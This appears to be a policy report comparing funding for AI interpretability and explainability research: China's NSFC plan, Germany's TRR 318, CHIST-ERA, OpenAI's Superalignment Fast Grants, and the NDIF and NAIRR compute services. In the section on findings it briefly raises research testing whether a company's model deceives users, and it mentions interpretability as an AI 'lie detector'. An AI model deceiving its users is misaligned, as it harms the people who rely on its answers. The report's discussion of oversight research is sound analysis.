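NSFC uses the term "major research plan" for a cluster of projects with a broadly shared goal. Proposals for new plans should assume a budget of 200 million yuan (about $28 million) from 2027 to 2034, according to NSFC's 2025 request for ideas, *关于征集 2026 年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告*. The plan on "explainable and generalisable next-generation AI methods" (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法) is older, and its yearly guides give only the cost of that year's projects.

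NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists three weaknesses of deep learning that the plan should address: it is not robust, it is hard to explain and it depends heavily on data. The plan is also meant to support China's "dominant position" in scientific and technological competition.

NSFC wants a mathematical account of why deep learning works and where its errors come from. For example, a network that misreads an X-ray may be too limited to represent the right rule, may have learned a rule that fits only its training images, or may have finished training before it reached the best weights. NSFC also wants new methods that combine explicit rules with learning from data, so that they are accurate and explainable without needing many labelled examples. Its third aim is to apply new AI methods to hard problems in the sciences and build open databases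 and software for that work. The latest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), repeats all three aims.

The plan has had three sizes of project. Cultivation projects are for new and exploratory ideas. Key support projects are for groups that already have substantial results and links to industry or users. Integration projects are for topics with a strong research base and major practical value. The table shows what NSFC planned to fund in three of the yearly rounds. The 2022 figures come from NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, and the totals are the number of projects multiplied by the size of the awards.

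| Round | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 projects, 0.8 million each, 3 years | 6–8 projects, 3 million each, 4 years | None | 34–44 million |
| 2025 | 15 projects, 0.4 million each, 3 years | 6 projects, 3 million each, 4 years | 3 projects, 8–12 million each, 4 years | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | None | 5 projects, 2 million each, 3 years | 4 projects, 3–5 million each, 3 years | 22–30 million |

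These sums cover only direct costs. The 2026 round is worth $3 million to $4 million (at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the March 2025 rate), about half as much as the previous round. It funds no small exploratory projects, and its larger projects receive less than comparable projects did in 2025.

As far as the guides show, NSFC brings earlier work together by inviting new, larger proposals, without formally merging existing grants. An integration project can have up to nine main participants and four partner institutions besides the lead. Some topics have become part of integration projects in this way. In 2025, NSFC offered cultivation projects on unusual events in network training, such as sudden jumps in error, and in 2026 it included the same events in an integration project. Combustion in aircraft engines was a modelling topic in 2022, and in 2026 NSFC wants an integration team to build at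 least three prototype engines with different levels of thrust. All project leaders must also share data under the plan's rules and attend a yearly meeting, so that groups working on separate topics at least hear about each other's results.

### What applicants must deliver

NSFC sets numerical targets for most of the 2026 topics. One key support project must produce a database of at least 100,000 designs for stellarators, a type of fusion reactor with twisted magnetic coils. An integration project on "world models", which generate video of how a scene will develop, must keep violations of physical constraints such as conservation of energy to 5% or less. These terms are closer to the US Air Force's specified topics than to DARPA's 2016 call, which left the method open.

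Researchers on the integration project on training must explain, among other things, why networks improve so regularly as they grow, and test their explanations on models with at least a billion parameters. Besides this theoretical work, they must design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and show that it beats the standard design for language models. A team that explained the standard design very well but found no way to improve on it would miss the target.

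The targets also look ambitious for the money. For at most 5 million yuan (about $700,000), another integration team must assemble tissue images and records from 500,000 patients at 100 centres, train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and validate the results at 100 or more medical institutions. A group starting from scratch probably couldn't do this, so the winner is more likely to be one that already has most of the data and a supply of computing power. That fits NSFC's requirement that applicants for the larger projects show a good base of earlier work. But if a group has already done much of the work, less of the eventual output is due to the grant.

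The eligibility rules also favour established researchers. Applicants must hold a senior professional title. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who have the least to lose by changing topic, can work on an NSFC project but cannot apply to lead one.

### What "explainable" covers in the Chinese plan

The Chinese word 可解释 in the plan's title can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", as the translators of the 2025 guide point out, so the title does not separate the two fields as English-speaking researchers do. In practice, the plan covers more than both fields. Only four of the 17 research topics in the 2025 guide mention explainability or interpretability, as does one of the 11 in the 2026 guide.

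Some of the theoretical work aims at understanding networks without using the term, so counting words understates the connection. The 2025 topics include "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones, and the mechanisms that let language models reason in several steps. The 2026 project on training covers why networks come to favour memory or reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study some of the same questions, but they usually examine the internals of a trained network, while much of the work NSFC describes is about how training produces such a network.

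In the scientific projects, a model counts as explainable if it agrees with what scientists already know. An ordinary network that predicts airflow through an engine may produce a result in which some of the air disappears. Researchers can prevent this by building the conservation of mass into the network. An engineer then has a reason to trust the output, but still does not know how the network reached it. One of the 2025 projects went further and called for symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit the data. If it found a formula linking a metal's composition to its strength, a materials scientist could read and check it.

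The topic most like DARPA's programme was a 2025 project on large models that diagnose rare diseases and can explain their decisions. NSFC did not ask the team to test whether doctors understood the explanations or made better diagnoses with them, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 guide requires such a test for any topic. Many of the other projects, including the one on stellarators, are about using AI to do science faster, so counting the whole plan as spending on explainable AI would overstate how much China spends on it.

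### The German centre "Constructing Explainability"

The DFG runs a general scheme for collaborative research centres, in which university researchers propose a programme on any subject. It does not issue a call on explainable AI. A Transregio (TRR) is a centre that two or three universities propose together. DFG's *Collaborative Research Centres* reports 257 centres in 2026, with a combined budget of €909 million, or about €3.5 million each.

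A centre can last up to twelve years, normally in three periods of four. Under DFG's *Guidelines Collaborative Research Centres* (2018), researchers submit a draft, discuss it with a panel from related fields and then write a full proposal. Reviewers visit the site, and a committee that includes scientists and representatives of the federal and state governments decides. Near the end of each period the centre applies again, and reviewers assess its results, its plans and budget, and its effect on the structure of the universities. Researchers can therefore plan well beyond the length of a single doctorate, but their funding is certain only for the current period. The grant does not pay the project leaders' own salaries, and the universities have to contribute staff and resources.

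TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", began at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in July 2021. According to *TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability"*, a page by the Paderborn research group DICE, the centre's central hypothesis is that explanations work best when the explainer and the listener build them together, which the centre calls co-construction. In most XAI systems, the designer decides in advance what the explanation contains. The rejected loan applicant from the start of this report might be told that her debts are too high when she wants to know whether the bank has counted a loan she paid off last month. A human loan officer would discover her question by talking to her. The centre's researchers want an AI system to do the same, so that the listener helps decide what the explanation is about and how it proceeds.

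This idea requires people who study conversation. TRR 318 has 23 project leaders and around 40 research assistants from computer science, linguistics, psychology, sociology, philosophy, media studies and economics. Some projects study how people explain things to each other, some treat explanation as a social practice, and others build systems that explain. L3S, a participating research centre, describes a project on metaphors, which draw attention to some features of a subject and hide others. For instance, comparing a network to a brain may help listeners grasp that it learns from examples, but may also lead them to assume that it has intentions. A computer science department probably wouldn't start such a project by itself.

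### What the centre found, and its renewal

TRR 318 reports that in the first period its researchers worked out how everyday explanations are structured and how understanding develops during a conversation. They then built the first systems that adapt an explanation step by step to the user's responses. They also found that what people want from an explanation varies widely and can change within a single interaction. DARPA's managers had concluded that users with different jobs need different explanations. If the same user's needs also change during an interaction, a designer cannot solve the problem by preparing one explanation for loan officers and another for applicants.

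When the second period opened in March 2026, TRR 318 summed up the first by saying that explanations are effective only if they take the listener's perspective into account. This is a strong claim, and the summary does not include a measure of the effect's size. The claim also differs from the original hypothesis, because an explainer can take account of a listener's perspective, for example by asking about her job beforehand, without letting her steer the conversation. To isolate the value of co-construction, researchers could let one group question a system and show the transcripts to another group, matched for background. If the first group understood the system's decisions better, taking part would have helped.

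DFG extended 32 centres in November 2025, including TRR 318. The announcement does not give the number it turned down, so it is unclear how demanding the review was. Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025) puts the new funding at around €14 million over three and a half years, or about €4 million a year. This is slightly more than the average centre receives each year. NSFC planned to commit about €4 million in total to its nine 2026 projects over three years.

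TRR 318's second period runs until June 2029. It is shorter than four years because the first lasted four and a half. The DFG had postponed the reviews of 24 centres to November because of the Excellence Strategy, a separate competition between German universities, and gave the centres temporary funding (DFG, 2025). TRR 318 was probably one of them, since its first period was due to end in June 2025. If it passes another review in 2029, it will have four more years.

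The new work focuses on context, such as the user's professional role, task and previous discussion with the system. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* links this focus to the right to an explanation in EU law and to the common criticism that developers' needs have shaped XAI more than users' needs have.

### The European CHIST-ERA call of 2019

CHIST-ERA is a network of national research funders, mostly European, that publishes joint calls. Its *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) offered about €16 million for two topics, explainable machine learning and computing for environmental sustainability. Funders from 24 countries and Québec took part, but those in Sweden and the United Kingdom joined only for explainable AI. Each team needed partners in at least three countries, and each partner received funding from its own national funder. ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, an entry in a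 database of joint European calls, records 162 short proposals, 79 full proposals and 18 funded projects across the two topics, a success rate of 11%.

At least seven of the 18 projects were on explainable AI. Six appear in ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021), the French funder's list of projects with French partners, and cover subjects such as medical imaging, face recognition and machinery maintenance. If each of the seven received the €0.8 million to €1 million that CHIST-ERA calls a typical request, together they cost between €5.6 million and €7 million. ERA-LEARN's entry contains no final review or results. One of the seven ran until July 2025, according to its website, *A CHIST-ERA IV Explainable Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence (XAI), Call 2019*, so any review of all the projects would have to be recent.

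### How a definition selects disciplines

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that finds tumours in tissue images, and researchers want funding to make it explainable. Each programme would suit different proposals, few of which would fit the other two. Under the Chinese plan, a mathematician could propose to study how training produced the network's errors, or a biologist could help build known facts about cells into it. At the German centre, a linguist might record how pathologists question each other about a difficult sample, and a computer scientist might then build a system that answers such questions. For CHIST-ERA, a hospital, an engineering department and an ethicist from three countries could together design an interface, look for bias in the images and measure whether doctors' trust in the system changed.

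A definition has this effect largely because it determines what counts as success, and so who is qualified to achieve it. If success means a theorem or a model that obeys the laws of physics, a team doesn't need a psychologist. CHIST-ERA told applicants that people with different levels of technical knowledge need different explanations, and that it was important to measure how well explanations work for people as well as technically. A team of programmers would have struggled to write a convincing proposal that met those requirements. DARPA got a similar result more directly, by requiring every team to combine machine learning with research on users.

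In Germany, researchers defined the subject themselves, so the disciplines already present at Paderborn and Bielefeld probably shaped the idea of co-construction as much as the idea attracted them. In China, NSFC publishes a list of topics, and applicants have to say which one their proposal fits. CHIST-ERA's approach was between these two, because it based its call on a workshop in Tallinn where researchers from several fields discussed the topic. A funder that wants to bring a new discipline into the field can't rely on existing groups to define the subject, since they are likely to describe it in terms of what they already do.

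None of this shows that changing the definition would have changed who took part, because the programmes also differ in their countries, budgets and rules. The funders' documents described here report the number of projects and the amount of money, and none compares funded groups with similar groups that did not get funding. The DFG's reviews assess whether a centre has done good work, but they don't show whether the linguists and computer scientists at Paderborn and Bielefeld would have worked together on explanation with smaller grants.

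CHIST-ERA could make such a comparison fairly easily, because 61 teams wrote full proposals in 2020 and did not win. It could check how many of the teams working on explainable AI continued without its funding, and whether their members kept publishing with people from other disciplines. The United Kingdom could plan a comparison in advance. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a call for high-risk fundamental research on explainable AI that closes on 20 October 2026. It offers £12.05 million in awards of up to £602,500, enough for 20 projects of the maximum size.

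## Company money: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had formed the team that summer to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to choose projects in four weeks, whereas public funders usually take months.

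In its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

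OpenAI named three main topics but welcomed others:

- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** asks whether a powerful model can learn the right behaviour from a supervisor less capable than itself.
- **Interpretability** meant understanding model internals, and perhaps using them to build a lie detector for AI.
- **Scalable oversight** uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems.

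### Terms and speed

Grantees only had to send a short email every quarter and a write-up at the end, though OpenAI also expected them to make their results public. According to OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, universities would generally receive the money as a gift, with indirect costs limited to 10% of the project's direct costs. Under that limit, a $200,000 award would leave at least about $182,000 for research. OpenAI would pay some multiyear grants annually, after a brief progress review.

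OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* explains that the company hoped to pay the fellowship's computing money directly to students so that students, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. The company also planned to invite grantees to an online discussion group and office hours with its researchers.

Applications closed on 18 February 2024. OpenAI aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval, so a laboratory could have been paying a student by mid-April. By comparison, the NSF commonly takes six months just to reach a decision.

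OpenAI could decide quickly partly because applications were short, but it received many of them. The University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next Generation AI Systems* reports that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. To decide on all of them in four weeks, reviewers would have had to assess nearly 100 a day.

With those odds, applying for a $200,000 grant was worth only about $3,700 on average. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spent $20,000 on each proposal, would have expected to lose money unless it could apply for much less. Even if each application took only three working days, worth $500 a day, applicants together spent about $4 million competing for $10 million. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts this kind of waste when a funder can support only a few proposals.

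### Where the money went

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of projects, but US non-profits must report their larger grants. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 from OpenAI's non-profit parent lists 13 "Superalignment Research Grant" payments to 12 academic institutions.

| Institution | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
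| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
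| Washington University in St Louis | $133,000 |

These payments total $4.68 million, of which Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received 41%. The non-profit research group EleutherAI received another $250,000. The median payment to a university was $200,000, which might support a doctoral student for two or three years. The payments to Cornell and Pennsylvania match the value of the student fellowship, so they may be fellowships that OpenAI paid through the universities.

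The return accounts for about half of the $10 million. It reports no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations, so any such awards must have come from another part of OpenAI or from Schmidt, or been made in another year. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, claimed that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. The non-profit received $5.0 million in contributions in 2023, which is consistent with the claim, but the return's income summary does not identify the donor. If the claim is right, much of the programme's money came from philanthropy rather than from OpenAI.

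The return does not list the projects' topics, so the share that went to interpretability is unknown. The clearest university example is an Oxford project led by Philip Torr that uses mechanistic interpretability to study how language models reason (University of Oxford, *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). The grant supports a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal.

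The announcement names no papers, but two fit the people and the subject. In *SAGE*, released in October 2024, Venhoff, Torr and two other members of the project proposed a way to test sparse autoencoders on large models. Such testing is difficult because nobody knows in advance which features an autoencoder should find. Their method locates the activations that matter for a particular task, works out what the features there should be and compares the autoencoder's features with them. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Torr and colleagues found patterns of activation associated with behaviours such as expressing doubt or abandoning a line of reasoning. Adding or subtracting a pattern made the behaviour more or less common. Two of the second paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so OpenAI's grant, if it contributed, was probably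 not the only support.

The Virginia grant went to a project on training methods, including how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent labels. Machine learning researchers studied that problem long before OpenAI made it part of weak-to-strong generalisation, so the description doesn't show whether the grant led anyone to change topics.

### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The team had lasted less than a year, though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

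The closure did not cancel the grants as a whole, since Oxford announced its award six months later. But the grants were gifts of money, and did not guarantee the advice grantees had expected from the team's researchers. Nor did they guarantee students further fellowships, which OpenAI had said it wanted to offer if the first year went well. No second round seems to have followed.

OpenAI continued its own interpretability research. In a 2025 review of AI safety work, Arb Research listed an interpretability team at the company but no named successor to Superalignment. The Next Web, however, identifies the Mission Alignment team as the successor. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, after 16 months. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2023 would have seen both teams close before the end of her third year.

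### Company support in 2026

OpenAI's newest programme for outsiders, a Safety Fellowship, is narrower. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and its priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor The Next Web lists interpretability among the priorities. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources, mentoring and credits to use OpenAI's models through its public interface, but no access to internal systems. They must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset.

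The same limit applies to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits and named interpretability as a suitable subject. Researchers can use the credits to test whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour, but not to examine the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's fellowship covers interpretability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Fellows receive a stipend, mentoring from company researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. At that rate, a $200,000 grant, about the size of Oxford's, would cover 13 months of computing, with almost nothing left for salaries. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind place students and fellows in research teams for several months, sometimes on safety topics, but Campus Technology notes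 that the companies don't always label the work as alignment.

These programmes support individuals, while the Fast Grants could support a laboratory. A fellow may return to her university with new skills and contacts, but her professor cannot use the fellowship to hire another student or maintain software.

Companies also give money through intermediaries. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists university projects on topics including cybersecurity and groups of AI agents. OpenAI has put $7.5 million into the UK's Alignment Project and, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, said it would not influence which projects are selected. In the United States, companies help choose the topics for the government's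 AI Forge programme.

### How far company money reaches

For their 2021 paper *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The share was 58% among those who had published on AI ethics, and nearly all of that group had a link to the companies when past jobs and funding as students were included.

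These counts measure professors' contact with companies more than their dependence on them, since a professor who once received a small award from Microsoft counts the same as one whose whole laboratory relies on Google. The four universities are also among the most likely to attract companies, and the figures predate the boom in language models.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's role in AI research more broadly in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), the source of the MIT Sloan figures on doctorates and model sizes. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies, alone or with universities, produced 62% of the leading results on standard benchmarks in 2017 and 91% in 2020.

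Critics conclude from numbers like these that company money changes what academics study, biases what they find, and drains universities of staff. The evidence is different for each claim.

### Topics

The best causal evidence on how funding affects research topics comes from outside AI. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) followed researchers at 22 US universities whose narrow fields had sudden cuts in federal funding. Private money replaced part of the loss. The researchers published less, especially high-quality basic research, and produced more patents, which more often belonged to companies. The shift towards private funding probably contributed to these changes, but the study cannot fully separate its effect from that of losing public money.

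Company money plausibly moves AI researchers towards company interests too, but no comparable study seems to exist. The difference Strauss and colleagues found on misinformation is between company papers and university papers, not between academics with and without company funding. A professor may also seek money from OpenAI because she already works on alignment.

The Fast Grants were probably too small to redirect many established laboratories, if Myers's estimates hold even roughly. They could have more influence on students such as Venhoff, who had not yet chosen a subject.

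### Findings

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that sponsorship affects results. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and medical device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the product. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, so sponsors may influence what the product is compared with or which results are published.

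A drug company that sponsors a trial usually sells the drug being tested, but OpenAI did not own the interpretability methods its grantees were studying and would benefit from learning that one of them did not work. Its incentives would be closer to a drug company's if an academic used a grant to test whether OpenAI's own model deceives users. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that company funding biases the findings of university interpretability research, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Abdalla and Abdalla found that technology companies use tactics similar to the tobacco industry's, such as funding sympathetic academics, but they did not measure errors in AI papers.

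A company that makes a gift on the condition that the recipient publish has little control over the results once it has paid. It has much more control under the access agreements that Strauss and colleagues describe, which require its approval before publication. Even with a gift, however, a professor who hopes for another grant may avoid embarrassing the sponsor.

### Staff

The movement of staff is the best documented of the three. Ahmed and colleagues found that the number of AI professors hired by companies had risen eightfold since 2006. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers' employers through their publications and found a growing net flow from universities to companies. Deep learning specialists and researchers with highly cited work were the most likely to move. After researchers moved, their citations rose at first,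 then declined as they spent longer in industry.

Departures can also harm the students left behind. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), studied AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when tenured professors and deep learning specialists left. Start-ups are a poor measure of interpretability research, but losing the teacher of a specialised subject could plausibly reduce both.

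This evidence concerns companies' salaries and jobs, not their grants. A Fast Grant may have helped a student stay at university by paying for computing that she could otherwise have got only by joining a company. A fellowship under a company's researchers has a less clear effect, because it lets the company try out a possible employee. Universities' loss may also help interpretability research, if the person who leaves does better work with a company's models and engineers.

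### What companies know and own

The usual defence of company funding is that developers know which questions matter. They see how models fail in use and can tell whether a method is efficient and reliable enough for a real product. Google DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders was useful for this reason. An academic who had worked only on small demonstrations might have spent longer improving a method that developers would not use.

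But a developer knows best which questions matter to its own work, and it may have little interest in whether a rejected loan applicant can understand an explanation, or in a method that would let regulators detect faults the company had missed. A company's priorities also change quickly. Interpretability was one of OpenAI's three main topics in 2023 but is missing from the published priorities of its 2026 fellowship. Universities that took their agenda from OpenAI alone would have had to change it in the middle of a doctorate.

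The argument that companies can lend models nobody else has is stronger, because no public grant can buy the weights of a closed model from an unwilling owner. So far, though, companies have offered outsiders less than that. Under their published terms, the Fast Grants provided money and conversation, and OpenAI's 2026 fellowship excludes access to internal systems. Letting a university team inspect a leading model's activations and publish whatever it found would help interpretability research more than another $200,000.

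## Access to models and computing: the US National Deep Inference Fabric

The researcher in the loan example had to read and change the activations of the bank's network to find out whether it used district wealth. The interfaces through which companies sell access to their models do not allow this. She could do it with an open-weight model, but only on a computer that can hold the whole model, and the largest such models are too big for most university computers.

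The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to help researchers study models too large for them to run themselves. An NSF-funded team led from Northeastern University in Boston keeps large open-weight models running on a supercomputer and lets outside researchers experiment on the models' internals for free. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), who built the system, describe it in *NNsight and NDIF*.

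### The memory a large model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The memory needed is

M = N × b,

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes that store each one. Researchers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, has 744 billion weights according to NRP's *Available Models*, a list from another public computing service. It therefore needs about 1,490 gigabytes (GB) before it has processed a word. The table compares it with other models. The last column gives the smallest number of H100s, graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, that could hold the weights.

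| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| Kimi | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

Laboratories' equipment varies widely. NDIF's developers ran some of their speed tests on a server with four H100s and others on a machine with a single processor with 49 GB of memory. Four H100s have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 70B, but less than a quarter of what GLM-5 needs.

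A university's central machine may be large enough to hold a large model. The University of Utah has a supercomputer with 33 servers, each with eight processors that have 141 GB of memory apiece, or 1,128 GB per server. One server could hold Llama 3.1 405B and two could hold GLM-5. But a group would have to reserve both servers for as long as it wanted GLM-5 loaded. If it kept the model loaded all week and ran experiments for 20 hours, the servers would be idle 88% of the time. The group would also have to write the software that divides the model between processors and make its experiment work on the divided model.

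Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the memory needed for the weights but rounds their values. The rounding may not noticeably affect the model's answers, but it is a bigger concern for interpretability researchers because it also changes the activations they study.

Most researchers have worked on smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. They found that 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models came out during that time. The developers suggest that engineering and equipment were part of the reason. But small models are quicker to experiment on and easier to understand, and researchers who use the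 same model as an earlier paper can compare their results with its results. If researchers choose small models mainly for these other reasons, free access to a large model will change little.

### How an experiment runs

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. In one of the developers' examples, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its artificial neurons to 10. This changes the model's next word to one with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

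If F₁ is the part of the network before those neurons and F₂ is the part after them, an ordinary run on the input x computes F₂(F₁(x)). The experiment computes

F₂(g(F₁(x))),

where g sets three values to 10 and leaves the rest alone. NNsight does not run this immediately. It first records g, along with the points where g takes values from the model and puts them back, in what the developers call an intervention graph. The graph cannot contain a loop, so a change to the model cannot depend on a value that the model computes only as a result of that change.

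To use NDIF, the researcher adds one setting to her code. NNsight then sends the graph to the service, which runs it on a copy of the model that is already loaded. Llama 3.1 405B is split across many processors, each of which receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the weights. The service sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving. These may be a few numbers, such as how much a change raised the probability of "lie", so most of the activations don't have to be sent over the internet.

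Several people can share one copy of the model because each graph affects only its own run and never alters the stored weights. Anthropic built an internal tool called Garçon for similar experiments, but it lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy for safety.

NSF described access of this kind as "currently unavailable in academia", which was a slight exaggeration. Petals, a system from 2023, already ran large models across many contributors' computers and allowed some experiments on the models' internals. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary use. NDIF was much faster at experiments, because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back each time she changes them. For models with at least 3 billion weights, NDIF was also faster than running the experiment on a reserved machine. The developers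 ran these tests themselves, though the reason for NDIF's advantage over Petals is clear from the design.

### What the award pays for

NSF announced $9 million for the project. The award record, HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows a cooperative agreement running from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF initially committed $1.6 million and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025. The full $9 million would be close to what OpenAI offered in its Fast Grants, but would support one shared service instead of 50 separate projects.

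The award funds the service, the NNsight library and a training programme planned with a network of 63 universities and colleges. Most of the processors belong to DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF also supports, so the award does not include the full cost of the service.

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed four models: Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's instructions for new users also mention other sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers can ask the service to load more models, including copies that developers saved during training. Antypas's NSF presentation *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) described NDIF as a way to study models with a trillion weights. The largest model on the April list had 405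 billion and was almost two years old.

NDIF claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 citations. Its publications page lists 32 papers at leading conferences and other venues. The project asks people to cite the same paper whether they used the shared service or only ran the NNsight library on their own machines, so the citation count does not measure how many needed the service. Someone studying Llama 3.1 8B, for example, could have loaded it on a single processor. A better measure of NDIF's effect would be the number of papers on models that the researchers could not have run otherwise.

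### The National AI Research Resource

Researchers who need temporary access to their own machine can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR gives US researchers and teachers time on publicly funded supercomputers and access to services that companies donate. Its priorities include work on interpretability, security and trust. The main difference from NDIF is that NAIRR users generally have to load and manage models themselves, whereas NDIF's models are already running.

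*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five supercomputers with a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related processors, though not all of these are reserved for NAIRR. Academics can also request services from OpenAI and Anthropic, but without access to model internals.

An application is less than three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. Successful applicants hear within three months and must use their allocation within 12 months. NAIRR decides on small trials of up to three months within two weeks. This is much faster than an NSF grant, but applicants must be ready to start at once and need other money to pay their students. NDIF only requires users to register for a free access key.

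According to Antypas, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests by April 2025 and had 350 approved projects under way. Some of the other requests may still have been under review, so these numbers do not give a rejection rate. In September 2026, NSF reported a total of more than 800 research projects. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports about 900 research teams and educators.

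The supply of computing power is small by industry standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the early NAIRR pilot had computing power equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. The total computing time it allocated to projects would probably have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. In 2025 CNAS called NAIRR's resources "only a fraction" of what leading companies could use. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who rely on such facilities and the cost of hardware are both growing faster than public investment.

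Even large donations of computing time provide limited help. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NAIRR one million hours of H100 time. One copy of GLM-5 would occupy three eight-processor servers and use about 210,000 processor hours a year, so the whole donation would keep fewer than five copies running for a year. Companies can also withdraw their support. In January 2026, NAIRR listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

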